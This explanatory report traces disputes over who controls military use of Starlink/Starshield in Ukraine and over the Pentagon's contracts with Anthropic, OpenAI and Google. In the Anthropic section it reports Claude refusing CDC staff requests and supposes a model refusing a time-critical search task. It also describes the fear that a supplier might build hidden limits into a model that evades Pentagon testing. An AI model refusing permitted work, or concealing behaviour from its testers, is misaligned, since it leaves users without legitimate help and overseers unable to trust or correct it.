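On June 1, 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, but it withheld the details. In July, the New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. Ukraine had more than 42,000 terminals at the time, so the Pentagon gained this power over about 1% of them, while SpaceX's own terms still governed the rest.

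The larger change was Starshield, which SpaceX announced in December 2022 as a service for governments. Isaacson describes it as Musk's way out of a role he disliked, because customers such as the US military would decide how to use it. In late 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was extending Starshield access to about 3,000 terminals in Ukraine.

Starshield users get stronger encryption and dedicated terminals, but Reuters explains that their messages still travel over the ordinary Starlink satellites. The Pentagon also owns some separate Starshield satellites, including a network for the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency. SpaceX builds and operates both Starlink and Starshield (Jones 2026, *What is Starshield?*). The Pentagon has therefore bought the right to set the rules on a network that SpaceX still runs.

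Ukraine and its European backers have looked for an alternative to Starlink, but other providers can so far offer only a backup. Eutelsat, the French company that owns the OneWeb network, told Reuters in April 2025 that it had fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine and that Germany was paying for the service. OneWeb has a little over 600 satellites. The European Union ordered its own network, IRIS², in December 2024 but does not expect full service until about 2030.

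### Pressure on Ukraine and on SpaceX in 2025

Reuters, citing three sources, reported in February 2025 that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Kyiv to sign over rights to its critical minerals. Musk said the report was false. If it was true, Washington was using a private company's service as a bargaining chip. It did not need SpaceX's agreement to make the threat, because Ukraine could not be sure that Musk would refuse to cut the service.

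In March Musk wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off. Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, replied that Poland paid about $50 million a year for the service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk called him a "small man" but promised that SpaceX would never turn off the terminals, however much he disagreed with Ukraine's policy. Musk gave up nothing by making this promise, and the same was true of Ren Zhengfei's promise that Huawei would refuse to spy.

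On June 5, 2025, Musk quarrelled publicly with President Trump over a tax and spending bill. Trump suggested saving money by cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat a few hours later, after a stranger on X advised him to calm down. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that it could not do without most of them.

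Neither man carried out his threat, because each side depended on the other. The government could not easily cancel its contracts because it had no other supplier for much of what SpaceX provided, and SpaceX needed federal money and launch licences. This prevented a rupture, but the two sides still had no rule for handling the next dispute.

### Russian terminals and the approved list

Russian troops had also been using Starlink terminals, obtained through smugglers and dealers in other countries. In January 2026 Ukraine reported finding them on Russian strike drones. Fedorov, by then defence minister, asked SpaceX for help, and the company limited how fast terminals could move and stay connected. Musk said on February 1 that the company's steps had worked. Ukraine's government then registered the terminals of its soldiers, businesses and households on an approved list. Over the following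 days SpaceX blocked all other terminals in the country, and Russian military bloggers complained of lost communications.

SpaceX's interests matched Ukraine's here, and the list controlled access much more precisely than closing a cell would. SpaceX could tell Ukrainian users from Russian ones because Ukraine supplied the names. The list also shows that SpaceX had the technical means to shut out Russian users earlier, although it would have needed Ukraine's cooperation to avoid cutting off Ukrainians.

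### The slowdown of October 2026

According to Mukhina's *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government* (2026), terminals on the ordinary Starlink service stop working on drones flying faster than about 160 km/h, so faster drones need Starshield. On October 13, 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began, without warning, to lose their connection when they moved fast. Two days later, a person in Ukraine's defence ministry said they were working again, but only up to 160 km/h (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). Starshield thus seems to have lost its advantage over the civilian service.

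The cap disrupted strikes on Russian forces in occupied territory. It also slowed the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russia's Shahed attack drones, while Russia was launching more than 2,000 drones a week. Zelensky said on October 24 that speeds were "where they need to be" again (Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026)).

Nobody has accepted responsibility for the Starshield cap. Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits. Two US officials and a Western official told a news agency, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the order had come from inside the White House, which had told Pentagon leaders that the service needed to slow down. A senior US official said the president had made no such request.

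Five days later the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk himself had ordered the cap (Reuters' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports*, 2026). CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributed the decision to Musk. Some officials told the Journal that Musk had acted without an order from Trump, but another person said Musk had first spoken to several senior officials, including Trump (The Jerusalem Post's *Elon Musk ordered the Starlink restrictions that disabled Ukrainian drones*).

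Both men had a motive. Trump was pressing Kyiv to stop hitting Russian refineries, which he blamed for high fuel prices before the November elections, and Musk had publicly agreed that Zelensky had "gone too far". The reports about the White House and about Musk could both be true, because someone in the White House could have wanted a slowdown and Musk could have told his engineers to carry it out. For the contract, it matters whether anyone with authority over Starshield gave the instruction. Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon, Starshield's largest customer, had issued no directive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Ordered Starlink Movement Limit Affecting Ukraine Drones, WSJ Reports* (2026). If that is true, SpaceX changed a military service without an order from the department that buys it.

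A technical fault is also possible. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, raised it when he backed an investigation, and a software failure had taken Starlink down worldwide for more than two hours in July 2025. But it would be strange for a fault to set the limit at the civilian speed. Musk also said on October 24 that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for offensive strikes, and that SpaceX had closed a "loophole" the previous week in response. Zelensky's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov replied that long-standing restrictions already made such strikes impossible (Associated Press' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026)). SpaceX may have tightened a rule for Starlink that also affected Starshield terminals on the same satellites. That would fit much of what both sides say, though no one has published evidence for it.

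The limits returned in November. Zelensky said on November 14 that they had been in place for five days and that the Americans were again calling them a technical issue. SpaceX denied making any change. Zelensky argued that limiting service in occupied areas meant partly accepting that those areas were no longer Ukraine's.

### Congress and the missing answer

In a letter dated October 23, three Democrats from Silicon Valley asked the White House who had authorised the cap, whose staff had carried it out and whether it broke a contract (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They wrote that either a contractor had made "life-and-death national security decisions" alone, or the president had restricted an ally's military communications. They also warned that foreign buyers would conclude that American technology was unreliable.

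Other inquiries have made little progress. The Associated Press reported on October 28 that the Pentagon's inspector general had refused a bipartisan request to investigate (*Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine*, 2026). Two weeks later, more than 100 members of Congress demanded an explanation and the restoration of service, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US Congress presses Trump and Musk over Ukraine's loss of Starshield access*. Senators were again asking who had ordered the limits when Bellini (2026) described the November slowdown in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*.

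The most serious threat came from Jim Himes, the Democrat due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027. On November 20 he wrote to Musk that SpaceX's "potentially unilateral modification" of a government contract cast doubt on every government contract with the company. He argued that owning the satellites does not entitle SpaceX to change a service the government has bought. His committee could "ring-fence" money in the annual intelligence bill, withholding it until SpaceX meets conditions. Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, notes that Congress has imposed no restriction so far and that Himes may lack the votes. The same day CNN reported that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told lawmakers that the original decision came from the White House. SpaceX clearly benefits from that account,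 but the defence officials have less reason to favour it.

### What the contracts settled

The contracts settled who pays and, on paper, who sets the limits. Ukraine no longer depends on SpaceX's charity for its Starshield terminals. In 2022 Musk could call a limit on the terminals his own decision, but now he has to justify it as the government's. Because a contract exists, Himes can accuse SpaceX of modifying it.

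The Pentagon's contracts with SpaceX did not settle who operates the controls. If SpaceX's engineers can change the speed limit, a clause giving the Pentagon that power works only if they wait for an instruction and someone can check that they did. A better contract would require a written government order for each change and give the customer a log of every setting. The terms of the existing contracts are mostly secret, so they may already require this, but in that case the government could have named the person responsible by now. Ordinary Starlink terminals have no such protection. SpaceX decides what counts as an offensive strike on those, and Musk announced its decision on X in October.

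In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models and has its own agreement with the Pentagon, so Musk's discretion now extends to AI. Whether he could cut the Pentagon off from Grok, as SpaceX can cut off a Starlink terminal, depends on whether xAI runs the model as a service or has given the Pentagon a copy.

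## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2024 to March 2026

Unlike SpaceX with Ukraine's army, Anthropic could not switch off or slow down its model, Claude, once it had delivered a copy for military use. Only a contract limited what the Pentagon did with it. In early 2026 the two sides fell out over the contract's terms, and the government ordered its agencies and military contractors to drop the company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in its August 2026 order, and neither side disputed most of them in court.

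### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

The US military began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov on its partners' platforms. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, the company trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than the commercial version, which may refuse to work with it.

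In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified data. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July, and in August the GSA agreed to supply Claude Gov to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Anthropic's terms contained the two limits that later caused the dispute throughout this period, and also when the Pentagon gave the company its Top Secret clearance.

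According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Claude was reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified systems by March 2026. The Pentagon could change suppliers but could not replace Claude immediately, which helps explain why it wanted six more months of service from a company it had just declared a danger.

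### What Anthropic could control

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs live safeguards that can sometimes block harmful activity, and holds customers to its usage policy.

Claude Gov has its own training and usage policy. It has no safeguards that can block a request, only the monitor whose scores Anthropic cannot read. The usage policy was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

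A deployed model does not learn from use or change on its own. Anthropic cannot send it an update and has to train a new model to replace it. Before the Pentagon puts a new model into service, cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security. The Pentagon also gives it prompts that resemble real tasks and compares its answers with people's. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these tests.

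### "All lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's network for unclassified AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "for all lawful uses". According to Anthropic, the department had not insisted on this before. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

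Amodei then negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive. From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, they traded emails and draft contract language. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in San Francisco, described these private talks as consistently respectful. In public, Michael accused Amodei of having a "God complex" and warned that no private company should dictate the military's options (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war*).

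The two sides disagreed less about what the Pentagon would do than about who could object to it. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the department little at first. But with those limits in the contract, Anthropic would have had grounds to complain of a breach, and somebody would have had to decide what counted as "mass" surveillance or "autonomous" warfare. Under "all lawful uses", only the department, Congress and the courts would have had a say.

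On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy memo that left Michael little room to compromise. Under the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered that "any lawful use" be put into every AI contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also wanted military AI to work "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". An exception for Anthropic would have undermined the rule Hegseth had just made. He also had alternatives to Anthropic, since xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were both due to join GenAI.mil.

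### The reasons for the two red lines

Amodei objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. This objection might no longer apply if a later model did well in realistic tests. Anthropic only had to show that it did not yet trust Claude to control such weapons, not that they are always wrong.

On surveillance, the company warned that Claude might collect too much and argued that AI makes surveillance possible in ways that existing law does not address. An agency might lawfully hold many separate records about each person in a city but lack the staff to join them into profiles. An AI system might do that in days. A promise to stay within the law therefore protects people less than it did when surveillance took more work. Unlike the argument about weapons, this one becomes stronger as models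 improve.

On January 15 Amodei wrote to Michael that his own proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise. But his objections were not only technical. In a public essay that month he called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Anthropic later told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

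Anthropic was harder to bargain with because its objections concerned both reliability and values. The Pentagon could run tests to answer a claim about reliability, but not to settle a disagreement about values. Officials could reasonably wonder whether the company would keep its limit on weapons even after the technology improved. Michael asked Amodei to trust the department's "principle of all lawful use cases", which did not address the complaint that the law had fallen behind.

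Both sides made the dispute public. Newspapers described their positions in January and February, often citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. Hegseth said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei discussed the issue with the New York Times on February 12. Both negotiators complained in their emails about the "noise".

### The February 24 meeting

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a statement to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. According to Heck, he did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to sabotage.

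Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that its products endanger national security systems, and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

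These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to lose. They make more sense as bargaining, since either would have hurt Anthropic. But if Hegseth chose them for that reason, the Pentagon's later claim that it had found a real security risk is less credible.

Amodei replied publicly on February 26. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted, because some uses could undermine democratic values and others were beyond what the technology could safely do.

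### The two posts of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon, however, would have six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

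A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but that it would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

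That is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but a much weaker one for the ban on contractors' dealings. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll, which has nothing to do with who commands the army.

The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform that day, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission soon followed. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent the company stop-work orders. But a week into the war on Iran, Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude to help identify potential targets.

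More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about how the ban would affect them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The refusal also won it admirers, and Claude briefly topped Apple's list of free downloads, according to The Decoder.

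### The designations and the "very close" email

On March 4 Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, dated March 3, that made the designation official. One relied on Section 3252, a law that covers only the Pentagon, and the other on Section 4713, which other agencies can use too. Congress wrote both with saboteurs and hostile powers in mind. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* records that Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation.

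The letters were narrower than Hegseth's post. They excluded Anthropic from military contracts and subcontracts but did not forbid contractors to deal with it on other business. Amodei told customers that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected because the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to an appeals court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Michael similarly said on a podcast that week that Boeing was welcome to use Claude to build commercial jets, but that he did not want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons for him, Semafor reported. Contractors also had to certify that they were not using Claude in Pentagon work, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*.

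The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The department also cancelled the $200 million agreement.

Hegseth told Congress that he had based his finding partly on "a risk analysis", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. The analysis was a four-page memo by Michael dated March 2, three days after Hegseth publicly announced the designation and called it final. The letters did not explain the factual basis for the finding, and Anthropic did not see the memo until March 19, after it had sued.

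Negotiations continued after Michael called the company an unacceptable national security threat on March 2. On the morning of March 4 he sent Amodei an email with what appears to be new contract language attached. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time.

That same day The Information published a memo Amodei wrote to his staff on February 27. In it he called the safety terms in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and said the government disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. Semafor's sources said the leak infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat. The Pentagon announced on March 5 that the designation was in force (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). Amodei apologised for the memo that day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

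The leak cannot have caused the designation if Hegseth really signed it on March 3. The leak may have ended the talks by giving officials who might still have made a deal a reason to stop. Government lawyers later cited the continued negotiations as evidence that the Pentagon was not punishing Anthropic for its public statements. But the talks also make it harder to believe that Michael thought the company might sabotage its models, since a new contract would not have stopped a saboteur.

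### The fear of a supplier that interferes

The Pentagon's worry applies even if Anthropic means well. Suppose officers are using Claude to search hundreds of reports for a missile launcher that will soon move. If the model refuses the task, or the integrator stops to ask whether the contract allows it, the launcher may fire before the officers find it. The officers already have to obey the law and answer to an elected government. The supplier knows little about the operation and will not be responsible if it fails.

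Michael's memo went further and raised the fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", wrote that Claude could degrade as the company introduced new data, and warned that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Government lawyers repeated the argument on March 17, telling the court that Anthropic's access to the department's "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" would create an unacceptable risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

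Anthropic answered that it had no such access and that a fixed copy does not degrade. Michael had not identified any technical way for the company to interfere.

In a brief quoted by Law & Crime, Anthropic pointed out that the government had then shifted to claiming that the company might secretly build limits into a future model that the Pentagon's tests would miss. Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet. That is a good answer to the charge of sabotage, but it is less convincing against a milder worry that Michael also raised, that the company's values would shape the model without anyone intending harm. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles it calls a constitution, and Michael feared that the resulting "policy bias" would make military equipment less effective.

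The government's lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusals of requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. But those refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC suspected malice. The Pentagon could also check for such refusals when it tested Claude Gov.

Accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed this worry either, because a contract does not change how a model behaves. Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid the designation by giving in on February 27, but Judge Lin noted that, on the government's own argument, giving in would not have prevented it.

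### The call for permission

Michael's memo also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He elaborated in a court declaration on March 24, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines.

This understandably alarmed him. An officer who needs an answer in minutes would have to find the right executive, who might not be cleared to hear about the operation and might say no. If the officer called during an attack, the company would be ruling on an operation already under way.

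Anthropic denied asking for an approval role. Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy, and said Michael's complaint referred to the company's offer of exceptions. Both sides may be describing the same conversation. Anthropic was offering to relax a ban it could have kept absolute, so it probably saw the phone call as a concession, while Michael, who wanted no ban at all, saw it as a veto.

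Anthropic and the Pentagon could instead have agreed on exceptions in advance. For example, the contract might have allowed a ship to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, after tests that both sides accepted. Anthropic would then have decided on that type of use months beforehand, and nobody would have had to call the company during a battle.

### The question about a live operation

Finally, Michael charged that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, although their contract with the Pentagon's main contractor clearly allowed that use. In his March 17 declaration, he said an unnamed Anthropic executive had made the comment to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software.

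He was probably referring to the January operation in Venezuela. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had grown concerned about Anthropic's support for its aims after hearing that the company had questions about how US forces used its AI there. From the Pentagon's point of view, even a question could do harm, because an integrator that hears its supplier is uneasy may hesitate before the next operation or doubt that it will receive the next model.

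Before Trump and Hegseth announced their measures, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of its tools. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or doubted that the operation was legal or right. The difference matters because an army should want its supplier to ask whether the software worked, but would have more reason to worry about a moral objection in the middle of an operation.

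Michael also complained that Anthropic had used private negotiations for its own publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic answered that it was defending itself against the department's public attacks and had a right to speak about AI safety. A buyer may well lose trust in a supplier that argues with it in the press, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere. But the government also called the company a security risk, and on March 9 Anthropic sued over that decision in San Francisco and Washington.

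## What OpenAI, Google and other suppliers agreed to, 2024–2026

Hegseth told Amodei in February 2026 that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google had each dropped or narrowed a published rule against military or weapons work. These changes came before Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language, and no public evidence suggests that the government forced them.

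### Three companies loosen their rules

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses, listing them among activities with a high risk of physical harm. OpenAI then rewrote the page and dropped the phrase without announcing it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A spokesman, Niko Felix, said the company wanted to take on some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The policy still banned harming people and developing or using weapons. But much military work involves neither directly, such as buying spare parts or summarising intelligence reports, and Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

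Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has long studied military technology, told The Intercept that a company cannot credibly claim to have no part in a weapon while supporting the command systems around it. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed with the defence company Anduril to improve systems that detect and respond to attacking drones.

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so it could forbid military use only through the licence. At the start of November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Llama. Days later Meta exempted US defence and security agencies from its ban, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The ban had mostly affected American contractors, which check licence terms, so Meta gave up little protection by relaxing it.

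In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technology. It cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

| Company and date | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "military and warfare" | No harm to oneself or others; one example is to "develop or use weapons" |
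| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The ban remains, with an exemption for US agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No technology whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | No list of excluded uses; a commitment to "appropriate human oversight" and to principles of international law |

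In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it made agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and all four labs, based on records obtained through a lawsuit.

OpenAI's public rules have since become more explicit. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar weapons development, procurement or use, and bar national security work "without our review and approval". But OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, so the limits on the Pentagon depend on its contract with OpenAI.

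### What "lawful" leaves open

Under "any lawful use", only US law and the Pentagon's own rules limit the Pentagon. Those rules leave it considerable discretion in the two areas where Anthropic set its red lines.

No US statute bans weapons that attack without a human deciding each attack. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that weapons pass realistic tests. Senior officials must approve most systems that select and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before the military fields them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who review them before development.

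These reviews could stop a badly designed weapon, but the directive does not define "appropriate". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an analysis by anonymous contributors who consulted a national security law expert, notes that the US government calls the term flexible and accepts that its meaning can vary between weapons and kinds of warfare. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, so a supplier that relies on it depends on the Pentagon's judgment. The Pentagon has good reason to want the freedom to interpret and change the directive, because a ship's crew cannot approve every shot against a salvo of incoming missiles.

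More law governs surveillance. The Fourth Amendment applies, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order before an agency wiretaps an American for intelligence purposes. Agencies may collect foreigners' communications abroad much more freely, but this also picks up messages to and from Americans, which officials call incidental collection. Roughly, an agency may not set out to gather Americans' messages in bulk, but it may keep those it gathers incidentally and search them for a particular person.

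These rules largely do not cover data the government buys. Brokers sell records of where people go and what they read online, and agencies can buy them as advertisers do. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, nevertheless bought Americans' location data without a warrant. The Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved the purchases, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

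The government can fairly argue that soldiers should not need a warrant for data any marketing firm can buy, and that Congress knows about the practice and has not stopped it. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to require a warrant for such purchases, but the bill died in the Senate. Anthropic's worry about AI joining scattered records into profiles still applies, because building profiles from purchased data would probably be a lawful use under current law.

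### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

On February 27, 2026, hours after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The next day he admitted the deal was "definitely rushed", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Military Will Not Use Tech for Surveillance or Weaponry*. OpenAI published part of the contract that day.

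OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language is looser, letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". Its ban on the system directing autonomous weapons on its own applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No statute requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment, so the ban may never forbid a weapon that the directive allows.

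On intelligence work, the Pentagon promised to follow the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and several other authorities, all of which it already had to follow. Putting these promises in a contract is still useful because OpenAI could end the agreement if it discovered a breach, whereas courts have often turned away people who suspected surveillance but could not prove it.

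OpenAI also claimed that the contract held the Pentagon to the law as it stood at signing, even if the government later loosened it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09 by date, but it cites the surveillance laws without dates and permits whatever is consistent with "applicable law". The expert Astral Codex Ten's contributors consulted thought OpenAI's reading was highly unusual.

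Some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause under which the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. They also recorded the Pentagon's understanding that this bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

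This amendment goes beyond existing law by forbidding a use of bought data that the law allows. Its weakness is the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". An agency that collects Americans' messages while looking for foreigners can say it did not intend to collect them. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the National Security Agency (NSA) did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. A few months later, Edward Snowden's documents showed that it did collect such data.

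Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling files on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson is not neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the published clauses do not define "surveillance".

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the company did not publish a clause saying so. Carson suspected that no such clause existed, because one would keep OpenAI's models out of much of the intelligence work on the war in Iran.

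OpenAI makes a better case on enforcement. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or block a request. OpenAI says it runs its models in the cloud behind filters that it can update, and that some of its security-cleared staff work alongside the government's. If those filters can block a lawful request that crosses a red line, OpenAI has more control over military use than Anthropic had. But that would mean the Pentagon accepted in OpenAI's software the kind of veto it refused in Anthropic's contract, although Biddle found that it had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". If the filters cannot block lawful requests, they restrict the Pentagon little more than the law already does. OpenAI has not published a contract clause that shows whether they can. Altman reportedly told staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the system.

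OpenAI also argued that a model in the cloud could not power fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model on board. Astral Codex Ten disagreed, since a model in a data centre could steer a drone over a radio link, as human pilots do. That is right in principle, although jamming and delays would make the drone unreliable.

By August 2026 OpenAI had published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which are more permissive than its February red line on weapons. They do not require a human decision on every action if people have made informed choices beforehand about the type of target, area, duration and constraints. They allow work on targeting after closer review, and do not rule out offensive operations. This approach resembles the Pentagon's in Directive 3000.09. OpenAI also wrote that it was not the right institution to oversee the government, and offered to help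 courts, auditors and lawmakers do so.

### Google's classified agreement

Google confirmed on April 28, 2026 that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quotes a clause under which Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Contracts normally use "should not" to give advice and "shall not", the phrase in OpenAI's amendment, to create a duty.

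Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, concluded that Google would have to remove a safeguard that blocked something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gave some guarantee against surveillance. But he cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract was public, so other clauses might undo the guarantee.

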